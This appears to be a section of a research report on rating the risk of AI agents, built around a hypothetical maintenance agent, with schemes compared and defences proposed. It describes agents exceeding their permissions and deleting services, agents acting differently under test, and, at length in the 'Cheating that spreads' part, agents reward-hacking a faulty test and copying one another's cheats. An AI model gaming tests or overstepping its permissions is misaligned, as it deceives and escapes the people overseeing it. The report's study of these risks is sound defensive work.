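Ghosh and her co-authors define blast radius by combining data sensitivity with the scope of the agent's actions. For the maintenance agent, this definition would merge a low rating with a high one and hide the difference that makes the agent dangerous.

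The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital industry regulator, IMDA, separates factors that affect the size of a harm from those that affect its likelihood. Factors affecting size include the scope of the agent's actions, whether people can reverse them, and which outside systems the agent can use. Those affecting likelihood include the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task, and the number of agents involved.

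The framework includes a case very similar to the maintenance agent, in which Dayos, a software company, built an agent to handle its own IT tickets. Before launch, the company scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
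| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer, subject to regular audits |
| 2 | 30% | Diagnosing failed connections | Diagnose, then wait for an engineer to approve the fix |
| 3 | 10% | Live deployments, permission changes | Nothing |

Under this scheme, the maintenance agent could probably restart a frozen internal service but not delete one. Dayos sells the underlying product, so the case is partly an advertisement. IMDA also gives no error rates. The tiers are hard to separate in places. Granting an access request, for example, could fall in Tier 1 or Tier 3 because it changes someone's permissions.

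### Where the schemes agree

The table compares the nine schemes on seven properties. "Partly" means a scheme includes the property within a broader category or measures only some of it.

| Scheme | Action authority | Reach | Reversibility | Autonomy or oversight | Memory | Links to other agents | Propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
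| Hsu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Tested, but not an axis |
| IMDA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| AWS | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Recursive Governance* | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Modelled separately | No |
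| Huang | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Li and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |

Every scheme includes autonomy, and all but *ASTELD* include something like action authority. Only three clearly treat reversibility as a separate dimension, and none rates propensity.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because these schemes are not independent. Huang began with the AWS matrix, for instance, and Liu and colleagues cite the Alliance's method as related work. Autonomy may also be popular because it is easy to describe in five levels, so popularity alone is not enough reason to include a dimension.

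### A test for a dimension

A property deserves its own rating if it meets three conditions:

1. Two agents that are alike in every other rated respect can differ in this one, and the difference changes the harm to expect.
2. An assessor can observe it before any harm occurs.
3. The answer changes a decision about controls.

These conditions resemble the ones behind *ASTELD*, except that a dimension must separate agents by expected harm and not merely by design.

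A simple model helps with the first condition. Let *a* be a harmful action, or a harmful sequence of actions, that the agent could take. Let *p* be the number of times a year it is likely to attempt *a*, *s* the chance that somebody stops it in time, *L* the full loss if nobody does, and *r* the share of that loss that people can undo. Then:

expected yearly harm = sum over all *a* of *p* × (1 − *s*) × *L* × (1 − *r*)

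Suppose the maintenance agent tries to delete a service by mistake once every ten years, nobody checks its deletions, and each lost service would cost $200,000. If a backup recovers 90% of that loss, the expected harm is 0.1 × 1 × $200,000 × 0.1 = $2,000 a year. Without the backup, it is $20,000. With the backup and an engineer who catches four in five wrong deletions, it falls to $400.

No company knows these numbers precisely, but the model is useful because it shows which quantity each candidate dimension affects. A property doesn't need its own rating if it matters only by changing a quantity that another rating already covers.

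### The candidates that pass

**Action authority** determines which actions are in the sum. If one agent can restart services and an otherwise identical agent can also delete them, the second is more dangerous. An assessor can see the difference in the permission settings, and the company can remove the permission to delete services or require approval for each deletion.

The rating should reflect the worst thing the agent may do, because a count of tools can mislead. Thirty tools for reading logs are less dangerous than one for deleting servers. The weights in *Recursive Governance* could correct for this, but the result would then depend almost entirely on the weights.

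**Reach** affects the size of the loss and who bears it. Permission to delete the staff newsletter is the same kind of authority as permission to delete the booking service, but far fewer people would notice if the newsletter disappeared. An assessor can find much of an agent's reach by listing the systems its credentials open and the people who depend on those systems. A company can reduce reach by using separate credentials for each system. A single rating for reach can replace ARC's decision scope, system reach and blast radius.

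An agent's ability to go beyond its granted permissions also belongs under reach. A model that is better at getting through defences is more dangerous than an otherwise identical one only because it can affect more systems, so a separate rating would count the same danger twice. The assessor should instead record both what the agent's permissions cover and what it could plausibly get to if it tried. The second is harder to observe because it depends on hacking tests and on the strength of the company's own barriers.

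**Reversibility** depends partly on the action, as in the twelve classes, and partly on the agent's environment, such as the disaster backups that rescued PocketOS. Hsu and colleagues therefore record reversibility separately as well as using it to order the classes.

Assessors should ask whether people can undo an action's consequences, since undoing the action may not be enough. If an agent grants someone access by mistake, the company can withdraw it, but that person will still know what they read. IMDA makes a similar point about changes that create obligations, such as entering into a contract. The maintenance agent's promise to a supplier is one of these changes.

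**Oversight** determines the chance that somebody stops a harmful action. It depends on the agent's speed as well as on the approval rules. A supervisor can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to decide < time until the harm is done

The PocketOS deletion happened too quickly for this. IMDA warns that agents' speed makes unauthorised actions hard to detect and prevent in real time, and that people who must monitor agents continuously grow tired of alerts and trust the agents too much.

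People can also check only a limited number of actions. If the maintenance agent takes 60 actions an hour and an engineer needs three minutes to check each one, checking an hour of the agent's work takes three hours. If only deletions and purchases need approval, and the agent makes two of those an hour, checking takes six minutes.

An agent's official settings can overstate how much people oversee it. OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, asks its user to approve each action, but Li and colleagues report that most users choose "allow always". *Recursive Governance* gives the second-lowest of five autonomy levels to agents whose actions go ahead after a timeout unless a person intervenes, but such an agent has almost no oversight if the timeout is ten seconds and it acts at three in the morning.

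Hsu and colleagues therefore look at what approvers do, including how long they take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they catch deliberately wrong proposals, which the testers would block before they caused any damage. If people approve by reflex, the agent moves to a more autonomous tier, regardless of its settings. The researchers add that an agent with no human approver and a well-tested safe shutdown may be less risky than one with an inattentive approver.

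**Propensity** is an agent's tendency to attempt harmful actions. Two agents that are otherwise identical could carry very different risks if their propensities differ, as OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra suggest. A poor result on a propensity test would justify removing permissions, adding approvals or choosing another model.

Propensity is harder to assess than permissions, which are written down. Assessors have to estimate it from tests whose conditions may differ from the agent's real work. It still belongs on the list, provided that assessors may answer "unknown". A manager who sees that answer knows to rely on the other safeguards. If the list omitted propensity, the manager could assume that somebody had considered it and found no problem.

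### The candidates that overlap

Traceability means that people can establish what an agent did and why. A log that nobody reads until the end of the month can't prevent a wrong deletion on the first day. If an engineer uses the log to stop the agent or repair the damage, that benefit already appears under oversight or reversibility. The assessor still needs logs to check approval habits and count out-of-scope actions, so the company should require adequate logs from every agent before classifying any of them.

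Memory is a separate dimension in ARC and a separate trait in AIVSS. It can make an agent more dangerous in two ways. The agent may keep sensitive data, which should raise its confidentiality score, or carry a false belief from one session to the next, which should raise its propensity. An assessor can capture the second effect by testing the agent over several sessions with its memory on.

Links between agents are the hardest case, because a group can do things that none of its members can do alone. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. If *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃ are the sets of actions open to the three agents, then the group can do at least

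*A*₁ ∪ *A*₂ ∪ *A*₃

and it can also combine those actions into new sequences. Tallam's intersection rule limits what a chain of agents should be able to do. The union describes what they could do if nothing enforced that rule.

It is best to rate a connected group of agents as one agent, on all the dimensions that pass. A separate rating for connections would rise with their number, even if every connected agent had read-only access. The group also needs its own propensity tests, since IMDA warns that testing each agent individually cannot predict all of the group's behaviour.

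### Five ratings for the maintenance agent

This leaves five dimensions. The first three describe how much harm an agent could do, and the last two describe how likely a harmful action is to occur and go unstopped. Recording the two groups separately makes sense because FIPS 199 also separates the size of harm from its likelihood. The list combines the schemes above, but none of them uses it in this form. The levels in the next table are also a proposal, and nobody has tried them on a real inventory.

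| Dimension | Low concern | Moderate concern | High concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action authority | Reads, analyses or drafts | Makes limited changes to internal records or services | Deletes, pays, makes commitments to outsiders or changes permissions |
| Reach | One minor system and its users | Several internal systems or a few outsiders | Essential systems, customers or the public |
| Reversibility | The organisation has shown that it can undo the effects quickly and cheaply | It can undo most effects, with some delay or cost | Some serious effects are permanent |
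| Oversight | A person examines each significant action before it takes effect | A person can usually step in before the harm is serious | Harm is usually complete before anyone can step in |
| Propensity | Relevant, repeated tests found almost no overstepping | Tests found occasional, minor overstepping | Tests found frequent or serious overstepping |

The company can now compare the maintenance agent with the newsletter agent and the old cleanup script. All three have the same conventional scores.

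| Rating | Maintenance agent | Newsletter agent | Cleanup script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | Low, low, low | Low, low, low | Low, low, low |
| Action authority | High: deletes, buys and emails suppliers | Low: saves drafts | High: deletes services |
| Reach | High: includes customers of the booking service | Low, if the agents it messages cannot act on what it tells them | Moderate: affects only services that nobody has used for 30 days |
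| Reversibility | High: backups can't undo an order or a promise | Low: an editor can discard a draft | Moderate: engineers can restore most services from backups |
| Oversight | High: nobody approves its actions | Low: an editor reads every draft | Moderate: engineers can check the list of unused services in advance |
| Propensity | Unknown: nobody has tested it | Unknown: nobody has tested it | Low: it follows a fixed rule |

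The maintenance agent needs attention first. Its AIVSS trait sum was the same as the newsletter agent's, and the autonomy survey by Su and colleagues would have put the script at the lowest risk level. The five ratings distinguish all three systems, and each high rating also suggests what to change.

The company could limit the agent's action authority by letting it switch a service off but not delete it, and by having the bank cap the agent's monthly spending. It could limit the agent's reach by giving it separate credentials for each application and none for the booking service. It could also block the agent's network access to systems it doesn't need, which helps if the model is capable of going beyond its permissions.

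To improve reversibility, engineers could keep backups in an account the agent can't open and choose suppliers that allow cancellations. To improve oversight, an engineer could approve every purchase and every email that commits the company to anything. In its advice on OpenClaw, IMDA recommends enforcing approvals through the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. To measure propensity, the company could run the agent repeatedly on copies of real tickets, including some with no legitimate solution, and count how often it oversteps.

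Several of these controls are forms of least privilege or separation of duties, which NIST's low baseline omits. If the company adopted them, the agent's scores for authority, reach and oversight might all fall to moderate. Its three original scores would stay the same, because the agent would still hold the same unimportant data.

Restarting a frozen service and deleting it call for different rules, even when the same agent can do both. The agent's overall ratings don't distinguish between such actions, so tiers like those at Dayos are better suited to setting the rules. The company could use the five ratings to decide which agents to examine first, then sort those agents' actions into tiers one by one.

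### When to classify an agent again

Liu and colleagues recommend a new assessment whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or setting change. Hsu and colleagues go further and attach to each agent's description a list of changes that would invalidate it. Some changes void the whole description, some require repeating only part of the testing, and some have no effect. A similar list for the five ratings might look like this.

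| Change | Ratings to review | Example for the maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Propensity, and what the agent could reach beyond its permissions | A more capable model might get through the firewall around payroll |
| New tool | Action authority, reversibility and propensity | A payment tool lets it settle invoices as well as place orders |
| New permission | Action authority and reach | Its credential now opens the customer database |
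| New connected agent | All five, for the group | The planning agent can now approve its purchases |
| Weaker safeguard | Oversight and reversibility | Engineers start approving deletions without reading them |

Some of these changes happen without anyone making a decision about the agent. An engineer might put a new application behind an old credential, which extends the agent's reach without changing its settings. The planning agent's owner might give it new powers without telling anyone who looks after the maintenance agent. Hsu and colleagues therefore also give each description an expiry date. In their two worked examples, the description lasts for one month or until a significant change, whichever comes first, while Stine and colleagues allow three years for a conventional category.

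Monthly reviews by hand would be impractical in a large organisation. Hsu and colleagues cite the bank BNY, which reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on a shared platform. They propose giving such a platform its own description, which sets a limit on what any agent built there can do. Software must enforce the limit, and if one agent gets past it, the descriptions of all the other agents that rely on that limit become invalid. If the maintenance agent's company ran its 200 agents on one platform, it could block all of them from deleting a live service without an engineer's approval. The company would still have to review an agent again when it gained a new tool, but the tool could not let the agent delete the booking service without that approval.

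## Can the missing dimensions be scored reliably?

The five proposed ratings are new, so it is unclear whether two assessors would rate an agent the same way. Studies of older scoring systems suggest that they often would not. Some dimensions are much easier to score than others. An assessor can look up an agent's permissions in minutes, but may need thousands of test runs to learn how often the agent oversteps.

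### What an assessor can look up

| What to rate | Where the answer comes from | Question or fact for the maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action authority | Permission settings | Its account may delete services |
| Reach within its permissions | Credentials and the systems they open | Its credentials open the booking service |
| Memory | Configuration | It keeps nothing after a session ends |
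| Reach beyond its permissions | Hacking tests of the model and of the company's barriers | Could it get through the firewall around payroll? |
| Propensity | Repeated runs on realistic tasks | How often does it delete a service without being asked? |
| Reversibility | Judgement, helped by practice restorations | Would a supplier accept a cancelled order? |
| Oversight | Judgement, helped by checks on the approvers | Do engineers read a request before they approve it? |

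Two assessors who read the same permission settings should list the same permissions. They might still disagree about the rating, for instance over whether data counts as deleted if the cloud provider keeps it for a week, but they can settle that by writing down a rule.

The company can also replace some judgement with drills. Engineers could delete a copy of the booking service and time the restoration, and Hsu and colleagues' method of planting wrong proposals would show whether approvers are paying attention. But a drill can't show how a supplier would react to a broken promise.

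Scorers could rely only on facts about an agent that are easy to look up. The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* recommends starting with Meta's "Rule of Two", under which an agent should do at most two of three things in one session: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. An agent that does all three needs human approval or another reliable check.

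Most assessors would probably answer these questions the same way. But the maintenance agent reads only internal tickets and logs. If the company trusts those, the agent does at most two of the three things and is allowed to work unsupervised. The rule is mainly a defence against prompt injection and does not cover the risk that an agent might misread a genuine ticket.

### A rule that puts nearly everything in the top tier

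Consistent scores are of little use if almost every agent gets the same result. ARC, the twelve-dimension scheme, shows how this can happen. Liu and colleagues convert an agent's scores of 1 to 3 into a tier as follows:

- **Low:** every dimension scores 1, and the average is below 1.5.
- **Medium:** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5.
- **High:** any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at the top of a separate five-level autonomy scale.

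Liu and colleagues say they included the average to separate medium agents from low ones, but it never affects the result. If every dimension scores 1, the average is 1. The average can reach 1.5 only if some dimension scores 2 or 3, and that already puts the agent in the medium or high tier. Apart from the autonomy level, which can only raise the tier, the rule is therefore

tier = max(score 1, score 2, ..., score 12)

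This is again a high-water mark, so the highest score on any dimension sets the overall rating. Twelve dimensions with three possible scores each give 3¹² = 531,441 patterns. Only one, with every score at 1, is low. The medium patterns contain only 1s and 2s, with at least one 2, and number 2¹² − 1 = 4,095. The remaining 527,345, or about 99.2%, are high.

A company's agents would not be spread evenly across the patterns, but the rule also puts many agents in the high tier under milder assumptions. If each of the 12 dimensions independently had only a 10% chance of scoring 3, 72% of agents would be in the high tier (1 − 0.9¹²). The real share would probably be lower, because high scores tend to occur together in the same agents.

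Liu and colleagues offer little evidence on how real agents would be distributed across high, medium and low ratings. They score seven illustrative profiles, one for each type of agent, without assessing any specific system. Four score high, three medium and none low. Even a tool that only suggests code as a programmer types scores medium, because it remembers the session and sees confidential code, although elsewhere in the paper they expect that kind of tool to score low.

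The profiles also rank the systems in an odd order. A system that only gives advice is in the high tier because it handles regulated data. The agent that makes purchases and payments is in the medium tier, partly because its score for action authority is surprisingly low. A company that followed these profiles would review the advice-only system before the agent that spends its money.

Liu and colleagues answer the objection that their rule is too strict by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards. This is a good argument for giving every agent with a dangerous property some minimum protection. But the rule doesn't help a company decide which of 200 agents to review first, and it gives no credit for partial improvements. The maintenance agent scores 3 on five dimensions, so the company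 could fix four of them without changing the agent's tier.

The five ratings proposed earlier would have the same weakness if a company reduced them to the highest one. Excluding "unknown", there are 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations of ratings, and 211 of them (87%) would be rated high overall.

### How often trained scorers disagree

The best evidence about disagreement comes from CVSS, which security teams have used for years. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 users of version 3.1 to score a few flaws from written descriptions. The scorers were inconsistent even on very common types of flaw, such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page that other people open.

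Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. Differences in training or employer can't explain this, because these people were disagreeing with their own earlier ratings. Wunder and colleagues found that accuracy depended more on the questions in CVSS than on the scorer's experience or knowledge of the documentation, though 30% of participants had never read it.

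One of the troublesome questions is "scope", which is whether a flaw in one component affects others beyond its security boundary. It resembles the question of an agent's reach. An earlier study left scope out because even the designers of CVSS disagreed about how to score it. CVSS 4.0 replaced it with separate ratings for the vulnerable system and subsequent systems.

Wunder and colleagues chose flaws and questions that they expected to cause trouble, so their results probably overstate disagreement in everyday work. But they also cite Holm and Afridi, who studied an older version of CVSS using mostly randomly selected flaws. In that study, 38% of the ratings differed in severity from those in the US national vulnerability database.

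Users seem to accept some inconsistency in scoring. In the survey, 85% considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% considered it useful. An agent classification could also be useful even if scorers sometimes disagree, as long as nobody treats a small difference between two agents' scores as meaningful.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret ARC's dimensions differently, but they don't measure how often. A company could find out for itself by having two people score the same 30 agents separately. It should not simply count matching answers, because that flatters a scheme that rates nearly everything high. Two assessors who each rated 90% of agents high at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. A standard statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

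kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two assessors agreed on 85% of the agents, kappa would be 0.03 / 0.18 = 0.17. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, so 85% agreement would be only slightly better than chance.

### Why adding up the ratings can mislead

A company that found three tiers too coarse might rank its agents by their total scores. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains why this is unsound. Low, moderate and high are ordinal, like AIVSS scores, so the numbers 1, 2 and 3 are only labels for the levels, and any other increasing numbers would do as well. But different numbers can produce a different ranking:

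| Agent | Action authority | Reach | Reversibility | Total if levels count 1, 2, 3 | Total if levels count 1, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | Low | Low | 5 | 7 |
| B | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | 6 | 6 |

Agent B ranks higher with one set of numbers and agent A with the other, although neither agent has changed. The trait sum in AIVSS and schemes that multiply two ratings depend on a similar choice.

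Totals also count some facts more than once. Krisper notes that if two factors always rise and fall together, the second adds no information. ARC has three overlapping measures of reach, so an agent with wide access would get extra points three times.

A risk matrix, which assigns a risk level based on ratings for frequency and severity, avoids addition but has other faults, such as ranking risks in the wrong order. In an example that Krisper takes from earlier critics, one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both leaks are in the most frequent class. The small leak is rated negligible in severity and gets a medium risk, while the large one gets a high risk. But the first machine loses 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week, compared with ten pounds for the second.

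Agents could easily cause the same problem because they can repeat a small mistake quickly. If the maintenance agent bought $20 of unneeded capacity five times an hour, it would waste $16,800 a week. An assessor who rated each purchase separately would call the harm minor and might rank it below a mistaken deletion that happened once a week and cost $5,000 each time.

Boundaries between levels can also distort scores. Under a safety standard for cars, moving a borderline hazard down one class can halve the development effort, according to Krisper. People whose budgets depend on the result therefore have a reason to argue for the lower class. An agent's owner would face similar pressure if a "high" score meant an engineer had to approve every action.

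### Estimating losses in money

Krisper concludes that organisations should give up risk matrices and estimate real quantities. One established way to do this is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which expresses risk as

risk = loss event frequency × loss magnitude

with the frequency per year and the magnitude in money. This puts a frequent small loss and a rare large one on the same scale. An ounce of fuel five times an hour would come out worse than ten pounds a week, as it should.

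The FAIR Institute applies the method to an agent that scans 500 suppliers a day for security problems and emails them about what it finds. It assumes that 0.5% of scans lead to a badly worded or threatening email, and that each of these emails costs between $50,000 and $250,000 in legal fees and settlements. From this it calculates 2.5 bad emails a week and an expected loss of $6 million to $12 million a year.

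But 0.5% of 500 emails a day is 2.5 bad emails a day, or more than 900 a year if the agent works every day. Even at $50,000 each, they would cost over $45 million. The 0.5% is also an assumption, so correct multiplication doesn't make the result reliable.

In a way, the mistake counts in FAIR's favour, because a reader can find it, whereas nobody can check the arithmetic behind the word "high". The mistake also doesn't change the decision. The FAIR Institute recommends controls costing $80,000, including a person who must click "send". At $50,000 per bad email, those controls pay for themselves if they prevent two such emails a year, or about one in every 91,000 scans. The company only needs to know whether the rate of bad emails is above that threshold.

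FAIR is less helpful when the estimates are very uncertain. Suppose the maintenance agent's owners think it will delete a needed service between once every 20 years and once every two years, and that each deletion will cost $50,000 to $500,000. The expected loss is then between $2,500 and $250,000 a year. Krisper recommends keeping such ranges and running a simulation, which draws thousands of random values from them and shows how likely the loss is to exceed any given amount. This reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure does, but it can't make up for the missing information.

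Like the three scores, FAIR leaves out losses to outsiders such as a misled supplier, unless the company has to pay compensation or the analyst chooses to include them.

NIST is encouraging organisations to make estimates of this kind. Its *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance on describing technology risks, including AI risks, in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with the organisation's other risks.

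### Measuring how often an agent oversteps

The frequency in a FAIR estimate depends heavily on an agent's propensity, or what it tends to do, but most measurements of agents don't cover this. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) organises metrics and benchmarks around five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time. It treats all five as capabilities, so the measurements mainly show what an agent can do.

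Some of the metrics for tool use come closer. In one benchmark that Lassiter and Bent describe, an agent is correct if it makes no tool call when none is needed, so an unnecessary call counts against it. Another metric, the Tool Dexterity Index, gives 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. If the maintenance agent handled 99 tickets perfectly and deleted the booking service on the hundredth, it would score

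(99 − 1) / 100 = 0.98

An employer choosing a capable agent would be pleased with 0.98. To measure propensity, testers have to count the harmful actions separately and record how serious each one was.

They also need many runs. If an agent never oversteps in *n* independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Gemma-4 had no violations in 60 runs of the calendar task, which is compatible with a rate of up to 5%. At that rate, a maintenance agent handling 100 tickets a day would overstep five times a day. To show that the rate was below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 runs without a violation.

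The result also depends on how the test is designed. *ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on 11 models against simulated attackers, and the average rate of harmful outcomes rose from 22.9% to 47.4% when the attacks were designed for agents. A published rate therefore describes an agent's behavior in a particular test.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Propensity can also depend on the other agents an agent works with. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running the model gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run automatic tests on its code. One test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it.

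The instructions told agents not to change the tests or write code that treated test inputs as special cases. An agent that couldn't finish the task had to stop and explain why. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code as accepted if it had passed the tests, including the faulty test. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

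In the first round, when the record was empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team members cheated when the record was empty and their instructions lacked the sentence.

Catching cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. The next agent saw the cheat in the record, usually marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents cheated anyway. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

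Vaid suggests two explanations. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, which would fit how often they mentioned it in their written reasoning. The record also gives them a method that works, which may be why many copied even a rejected cheat.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on new work. When they got a different problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. Most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and the rate was 39%.

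Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. Each network contained one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. The share of cheats among the remaining agents rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds in networks where the honest agents said nothing, but was 12% after three rounds where they posted warnings about the faulty test.

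Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is weaker evidence than the shared-record experiments because Vaid did not decide which agents had cheating neighbours, except for those next to the planted cheater. Some problems may also have been easier to cheat on than others. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

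The effect appeared in every OpenAI model in the study and in two small open models, but not in Claude Opus 5.5. When Claude could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs. Those runs repeated only 14 problems, so the result is somewhat less conclusive than one from 84 separate problems.

Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. So the study doesn't show how often cheating starts in real companies, or whether a maintenance agent would copy another agent's careless deletion.

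Even so, it is a serious problem for anyone who scores agents one at a time. An assessor who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would find occasional cheating and might rate its propensity to cheat as moderate. The same model with the same rules would deserve a high rating in a team whose record contained a cheat that had been accepted. If the maintenance agent can read how other agents closed their tickets, the company should test it with a realistic history that includes some bad work marked as resolved.

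The company should also repeat the propensity tests after editing an agent's instructions. The sentence about accepted code looked harmless and gave the agents no new tools or permissions, but it made cheating much more common.

### Do tests predict behaviour in use?

Test results can exaggerate an agent's propensity, as the hacking exercises of summer 2026 probably did, but they can also make an agent look safer than it is. Most tests are short and begin with a clean record, while an agent in use may work for weeks among other agents' mistakes. An agent may also behave differently if it believes it is being tested. Some of Anthropic's agents mistook a real company for part of an exercise. Conversely, an agent that mistook a test for real work might be more careful than usual.

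Tests may get the ranking of models wrong as well as the rates. In Vaid's study, the Claude model resisted copying better than any of the OpenAI models, but Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The two studies used different versions of the models, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that a company shouldn't assume one developer's models are always more reliable.

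The most relevant test is a trial on the company's own work. For a month, the maintenance agent could read every real ticket and propose actions while engineers carried them out. If it handled 3,000 tickets without proposing anything out of scope, its rate of out-of-scope proposals would probably be below 3/3,000, or one in 1,000, for that mix of tickets. The trial would also show how often engineers approved a bad proposal, but not how the agent behaves after one of its own mistakes has changed the system it is working on.

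### Severity scales and incident rates

Companies could learn from one another's agent incidents if they recorded them in the same way, but they have no shared scale for severity. NIST, NSA and CISA say that the severity of a control incident depends on factors such as what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems. They leave severity scores to future work and advise each organisation to set its own in the meantime. Two companies could therefore give the same deletion very different scores.

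*Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* describes a scale the US government already has for ordinary cyber incidents. An analyst chooses an answer in each of eight categories, and a weighted average of the answers gives a score from 0 to 100. One category is recoverability, which would be useful for scoring incidents caused by agents. Another describes the actor behind the incident, and it is unclear what an analyst should enter when an agent acted without instructions from anyone. Krisper's objection to arithmetic on ranks also applies, because the weighted average treats the answers as quantities.

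Conventional security also has trouble with shared records. Conard (2024), in *Quantifying the Severity of a Cybersecurity Incident for Incident Reporting*, writes that the field lacks standard ways to collect data and report incidents, and that new laws often require reports without making clear how anyone will use them. In May 2026, NIST held an AI workshop with more than 400 participants that covered harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists collecting evidence and sharing incident information among the areas for future work.

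Incident counts also need a denominator, the number of times something could have gone wrong. Cyera's list of 188 damaging incidents would be alarming if they came from 10,000 working agents and reassuring if they came from 100 million. Only the agents' owners and suppliers know how much work their agents do, and few publish it.

An agent's error rate also depends on which actions are included in the denominator. Suppose the maintenance agent takes 100,000 actions in a year, including 400 deletions, and two of the deletions are wrong. Its error rate is 0.002% of all actions but 0.5% of deletions. Most of the other actions are harmless, such as reading tickets and logs, and an agent could lower its overall rate by reading logs more often. To decide whether an engineer should approve deletions, the company needs the error rate for deletions, so it has to count each type of action separately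 from the start.
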